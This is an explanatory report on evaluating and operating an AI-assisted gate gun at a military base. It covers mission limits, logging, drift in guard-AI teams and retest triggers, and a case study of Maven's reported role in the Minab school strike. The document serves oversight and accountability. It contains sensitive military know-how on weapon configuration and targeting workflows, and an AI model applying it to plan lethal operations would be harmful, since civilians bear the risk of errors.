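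But skipping those three months could be worse. The base hopes that fewer than 1 in 50 falsely flagged drivers will run the line, but suppose 1 in 5 do. Guards would then face 10 of these drivers a month with the gun unlocked. If they wrongly fired at 1 in 12, they would shoot at about 10 innocent drivers a year while preventing about 4 attacks. Without the observations, nobody at the base would know about this until drivers started to die.

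Cutting the test therefore moves part of the risk from the people inside the base to the drivers, who had no say in the decision. In other cases the crew bears the risk. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the removal of many bureaucratic barriers but argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators will bypass a model if nobody has worked out where it fails. They add that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for reliable and controllable AI without naming an office to ensure it or funding the work. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so removing barriers has not been enough to keep the projects on schedule.

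Testing may not be the main cause of delay. Seven of the eight fast-track programmes that GAO examined in detail still relied on immature technology, and 40 of the 48 programmes it assessed reported staffing problems. These figures don't measure how much time testing takes, but they suggest that much of the delay would remain if testing were cut.

Some proposals would save time without reducing the evidence from testing. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that testers and operators join a project early, when changes are cheap, and that projects share simulation tools. It also suggests adapting test safety rules to uncrewed machines, since a crash is less likely to kill anyone. In December 2025 GAO also called for involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The Pentagon fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, but according to Warren and her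 colleagues it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

The base could also use interim approval, which Hegseth's drone memo allows when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Once the legal review is complete, guards could use the gun in daylight during alerts, when the base has closed the road to civilians. On ordinary days the gun would stay disconnected while observers watched the stop line. The approval should expire on a fixed date, because a temporary arrangement that seems to work can become permanent. If officials must sign an explanation when they refuse a weapon, they should also sign one when they approve a weapon with tests missing, naming those tests and the people who will bear the risk.

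## Configuring, monitoring and reassessing the system in operation

The officer's approval sets the outer limits on how guards may use RivalReveal. Within those limits, the base commander has to decide how they will use it on a particular day, which is the configuration step of SOTEF's operation loop. Once the gun is in service, somebody has to check whether the guards and the AI still work together as they did in the tests.

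### Setting limits for one mission

Boardman and McNeish list several kinds of limit that a chain of command can set: place, time, permitted behaviour, programmed responses to particular events, and criteria for switching the system off. Suppose a supply convoy is due on Tuesday afternoon and the base expects an attack on it. The commander might give these orders:

| Limit | Setting for Tuesday |
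|---|---|
| Place | Guards may fire only at cars between the stop line and the 40-metre mark. The gun cannot turn towards the market. |
| Time | The gun is connected from 14:00 to 16:00. |
| Action | A guard approves each shot. The barrier may rise for any flagged car. |
| Programmed response | If the video link fails, the gun locks and the barrier rises. |
| Switch-off criteria | Fog hides the stop line, or the second camera fails. |

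The order should expire automatically at 16:00, because a busy officer who had to cancel it could forget and leave the gun connected overnight. A technician should also repeat the acceptance test of forbidden orders with these settings, for example by disarming the gun and ordering a shot at 16:01.

Before the shift, the commander briefs the guards on what has changed since yesterday, where the AI is weak and who can stop the gun. A guard should then explain the plan back, because asking "Any questions?" reveals little. The crew can then rehearse three short runs: an ordinary attack, an attacker the AI doesn't flag, and a lost video link. If the guard in the third run waits for the gun to unlock itself, the briefing was incomplete.

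The commander may also decide not to use the system that day. In the staged attacks, adding the gun to the barrier prevented about 0.33 successful attacks a month, or 0.011 a day. Leaving the gun off during a one-day festival that brings hundreds of pedestrians through the target zone therefore raises the chance of a successful attack by only about 1 percentage point. Doing the same on the day of the convoy would be much riskier. The commander could also switch off the AI and keep the gun, but guards who have relied on flags for months may be slow to spot an attacker themselves.

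### What to log and watch

*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), warns that testing cannot stop at deployment and that testers' initial measures will not be the right ones. The base should therefore keep the raw record of each alarm, not just monthly scores, so that someone can calculate a better measure later.

| What to log | Possible warning sign | Possible explanations |
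|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Guards reject 90% of flags instead of 98%. | Guards are deferring to the AI, or it makes fewer false flags. |
| Decision times | The typical time falls from 2.5 seconds to 1. | Guards have become more skilled, or have stopped looking. |
| Near misses | The gun unlocks for harmless drivers more often. | Drivers can't see the stop line, or a diversion has brought strangers to the road. |
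| Surroundings | Twice as many pedestrians cross the zone. | A market has opened nearby. |
| Model updates | Flags double in the week after an update. | The update changed the AI, or the weather changed that week. |

Most of these signs have a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one, so the assessor can use the log to decide what to investigate but can't draw conclusions from it alone. A fall in reported near misses is especially hard to interpret because guards may have stopped reporting them. The base can check by comparing the guards' reports with the number of times the gun unlocked. Boardman and McNeish also want people to be able to report ethical concerns, misuse and loss of control. At the gate, guards should have at least one way to make such reports without going through their own commander.

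### A warning sign at the gate

Suppose guards have a second camera that shows the line of fire from the side, and they normally check it on 90% of alarms. In the last 50 alarms, about a month's worth, they checked it 38 times.

- Expected number of checks: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- Standard deviation: √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.1
- Shortfall: (45 − 38) / 2.1 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations

An exact calculation shows that a result this low would happen by chance about once in 310 months. A bell curve gives about once in 2,000 months, but it fits poorly when the normal rate is so close to 100%. Something has probably changed, but a base that watches ten independent measures every month should expect an equally rare result by chance every two or three years, so an alert should lead to an investigation, not a disciplinary hearing.

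Suppose that when guards check the second camera, they fire at 4% of innocent drivers who run the stop line, and that when they don't check, they fire at 20%. At the normal rate of checking, the overall error rate is 5.6%. If they check on 38 of 50 alarms, it rises to 7.8%, just below the 8.3% limit that the legal reviewer accepted. Guards would exceed the limit if they checked on fewer than about 73% of alarms, and 50 alarms are too few to rule out a true rate below that.

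The commander should then:

1. Disconnect the gun the same day and rely on the barrier.
2. Find out whether the guards really skipped the checks, or whether the camera or the log failed.
3. Sort the 12 missed checks by guard, shift, date and software version.
4. Correct the cause, repeat the trials and ask the approving officer to let the gun back into use.

If 10 of the 12 missed checks followed an update that hid the second camera behind a menu, the display needs fixing, but if they all came from one guard at the end of double shifts, the roster needs changing. Ordering everyone to check the camera every time would be quicker, but guards might then press the button without looking. To test for this, the base could stage a drill in which a cyclist appears only on the second camera, then ask the guard who was in the line of fire.

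### Why a trained team drifts

The team can change even if nobody updates the software. Because the AI rarely misses an attacker, guards learn to stop watching cars it hasn't flagged, so nobody is likely to notice when it does miss one. The AI can also come to reproduce the guards' habits if engineers retrain it on the guards' decisions. If guards always reject flags on the bakery's white vans, the retrained AI may stop flagging white vans.

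*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates this mutual adaptation. Its model tracks six quantities over time: human expertise, AI competence, shared situation awareness, trust, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. Feedback loops connect them. For example, if the AI does better than expected, people trust it more and give it more authority. Other loops are meant to reduce the AI's authority when the situation becomes uncertain or the person is overloaded.

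Their equation for authority, with the weights from their example, is:

Change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The example starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially grows at a rate of 0.18. Maathuis and Cools want authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but if uncertainty jumped to 1 at the start, authority would still grow at a rate of about 0.02. To make uncertainty stop automatic fire, a base would do better to use a fixed rule, such as "no automatic fire in fog", than a sum in which high trust can offset the uncertainty.

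In a simulated case, a person and an AI spend an hour judging whether a cyber attack on a city's air defences would do disproportionate harm to civilians. For the first 30 minutes, both learn, and trust improves. Trust then collapses, and the AI abruptly loses its authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, change or abandon the attack.

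The 44% has little meaning outside the simulation, because Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and weights and have not tested the model on a real crew. They consider the simulation a success because it reproduces expected behaviour, but they built much of that behaviour into it. One printed equation makes workload fall when the person does more of the work by hand, which contradicts their explanation of the equation. The model is still a useful reminder that trust, authority and workload change together, so an assessor who measures only one may misread the result.

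In an experiment where people worked with a robot on a search-and-rescue task, structured learning improved people's understanding of their partner but not necessarily the team's performance. More training in how the AI works may therefore not be enough to reverse a drift.

### When to test again

Some events should lead to a new assessment even if the log looks normal. How much of the assessment the base has to repeat depends on which earlier results the event has undermined. Some of these events also require a new weapon review.

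| Event | What may no longer be true | Depth of retest |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the AI. | The AI makes the errors that guards expect. | Run test images the developers have never seen. If the errors have changed, repeat the trials with guards. |
| The gun moves to a new theatre. | Drivers understand the stop line, and the agreed values and rules fit the site. | Repeat the full assessment, starting with the values and the law. Keep only the results for the hardware, and check those in the new climate. |
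| A new crew arrives. | Guards are skilled and check the second camera. | Train and test every new guard, then run an exercise with the whole shift. The AI needs no new test. |
| The enemy changes tactics. | The AI flags attackers, and the barrier stops them. | Stage the new kind of attack against the AI, the guards and the barrier. Repeat other tests if the remedy changes the AI or the display. |
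| The base connects another system. | Two warnings come from independent sources. | Search for failures in the connection, then test both systems together, including with false data from one of them. |

CDAO advises projects to save some test data for future use, and the retest in the first row depends on this.

Boardman and McNeish expect people to redesign and retest some systems quickly in the field, and they call reassessing human control during an operation challenging but necessary. One difficulty is completing enough trials. Suppose attackers switch to motorcycles on Monday, and by Wednesday guards have completed 10 staged trials without a wrongful shot. The base can then be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 26%, but the limit is 8.3%. Showing that the rate is within the limit would require 35 such trials, which would take guards away from the gate during an attack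 campaign. The guards would also soon recognise the few motorcycles available for the test, and the specialists who know how to run it may be on another continent.

A base can partly avoid this problem by testing several fallback arrangements before it needs them, such as using the barrier alone or closing the road to civilians. The commander can then switch to one as soon as something looks wrong. Justifying the switch takes much less evidence than showing that the gun is still safe.

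### Maven and the Minab school strike

The American campaign against Iran shows what can happen when nobody corrects an outdated record. The war began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System. This software combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff choose and plan targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that the command also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures describe the campaign's pace and do not separate Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's.

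On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Bloomberg's account, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), based on reporting by Drop Site News, gives 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

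Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They describe a series of failures:

1. American intelligence had classified the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the rest of the compound, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings.
2. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
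3. Before the war, staff fed the old classification into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the list-making that used to take hours.
4. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear.
5. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90%, and Central Command's team from 10 people to 1.

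The review in the last step was not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error. It is also unclear what the imagery showed. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that planners used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial images already showed the playground, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the images.

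### What is established about AI's part

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike, as NPR confirmed. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not released its findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The state's duty to verify a target applies whether or not AI was involved.

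On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The warning is reasonable, but none of the witnesses represented Central Command or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to reveal what Maven had shown the planners.

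| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command used AI tools in the campaign. | Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said so publicly. | Established |
| American missiles hit the school. | The preliminary Pentagon inquiry | Well supported, though the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The outdated entry passed through Maven and became a recommended target. | Unnamed officials from the investigation | Credible, but unpublished |
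| Staff relied too much on Maven. | The same officials | Alleged. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. |
| Claude selected or ranked the school. | Reports about Claude's role in the campaign as a whole | Not established |
| AI decided on the strike by itself. | No evidence in the published accounts | Unsupported. Cooper says humans make the final decisions. |

Some retellings drop these distinctions. NDTV's headline says that an AI "kill chain" was behind the strike, although the officials named AI as only one of several causes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is more careful and notes that the reporting does not establish that AI made the decision independently. In NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, former CIA director David Petraeus says he believes a human made the decision with AI's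 help. He is probably right, but that person may still have lacked meaningful control. If they saw only an outdated label before approving the target, they would have had the authority to refuse but no obvious reason to do so.

The same error could have happened without AI, because the old entry would also have misled people working by hand. In O'Connor's article, Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says that such casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors. AI may have contributed to the strike by letting staff process more targets than they could check, or by leading them to think the software had already checked them. Both explanations are plausible, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much either mattered.

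### The records an assessor would have needed

To find out, an assessor would have needed:

- the database entry for the site, with the dates of its last verification and of the imagery that planners saw;
- Maven's inputs, version and output for this target, including any instructions to Claude and its answers;
- what each reviewer opened, how long they spent on it and any doubts they raised;
- how many recommended targets reviewers rejected, and why;
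- the analyst's 2019 note and a list of who could read it;
- the contract and training material that described what Maven checks.

The number of targets can't replace the third record. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people work at once, and planners can prepare targets in advance. If 50 reviewers had each spent 10 hours, they would have had 30 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a witness at the hearing, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

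The rejection rate would show whether the reviews had any effect. If reviewers rejected 60 of 1,000 targets, at least some of them were checking. A rate of zero would mean that either the list was extraordinarily accurate or the reviewers' approval was weak evidence that a target was valid.

FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the US National Archives already tells agencies that rely on AI in making decisions to record its use and results. It also reports that two members of Congress cited a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. Investigators need records of near misses as good as those of fatal accidents, because near misses can reveal the same faults before anyone dies.

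### Turning findings into changes

Even the incomplete findings suggest some changes. Targeting software should show the age of the evidence beside each target and hold back any target that nobody has verified recently. Analysts' corrections should reach the main database. A review for civilian harm should be mandatory for targets chosen in advance, because planners are not responding to an attack and have time for it. If guards at the gate keep a list of suspicious number plates, it can also go out of date, since a stolen van may be returned to its owner. Each entry should therefore expire unless somebody renews it.

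Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible. But the function could make reviewers less careful. Suppose 20 targets on a list have outdated entries, and reviewers working alone catch half of them, so 10 get through. If the function catches 8 and reviewers then catch only 1 of the remaining 12, the total that get through rises to 11. The Pentagon should test the function and the reviewers together by planting outdated entries in target lists.

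War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that current human oversight cannot keep up with machine-speed targeting. It recommends that allied governments redesign oversight and agree now on which judgements must remain human. That would help, but governments also need to limit how many targets each reviewer handles, or the human judgement may become a formality.

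Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to such changes. When more than 120 House Democrats wrote in March, the Pentagon cited its investigation and declined to answer questions about Maven publicly. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote again in September about the risk of faulty AI-assisted operations. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to delay the findings until after the elections. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid. Some details must stay secret to protect intelligence sources, but a public summary could give the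 age of the imagery and the number of reviewers without exposing anyone.

**Weak reporting channels** are harder to see from outside. The analyst in 2019 noticed the changes, but the note didn't reach the people who needed it. A better channel would send the note to a named person who must correct the entry or explain why not, and would warn anyone who tries to use it in the meantime. Somebody also needs time to deal with such notes, which is difficult for a team of one. Investigators should follow the whole chain, because if they stop at the last officer who approved the target, that officer may become a moral crumple zone.

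A contract can result in nobody doing a necessary task. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often understand the arrangement differently. A contract should therefore require the supplier to state on the screen what the software does not check, and to give investigators the software's logs after an accident. It should also specify any features the buyer wants for protecting civilians. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, and so don't get them.
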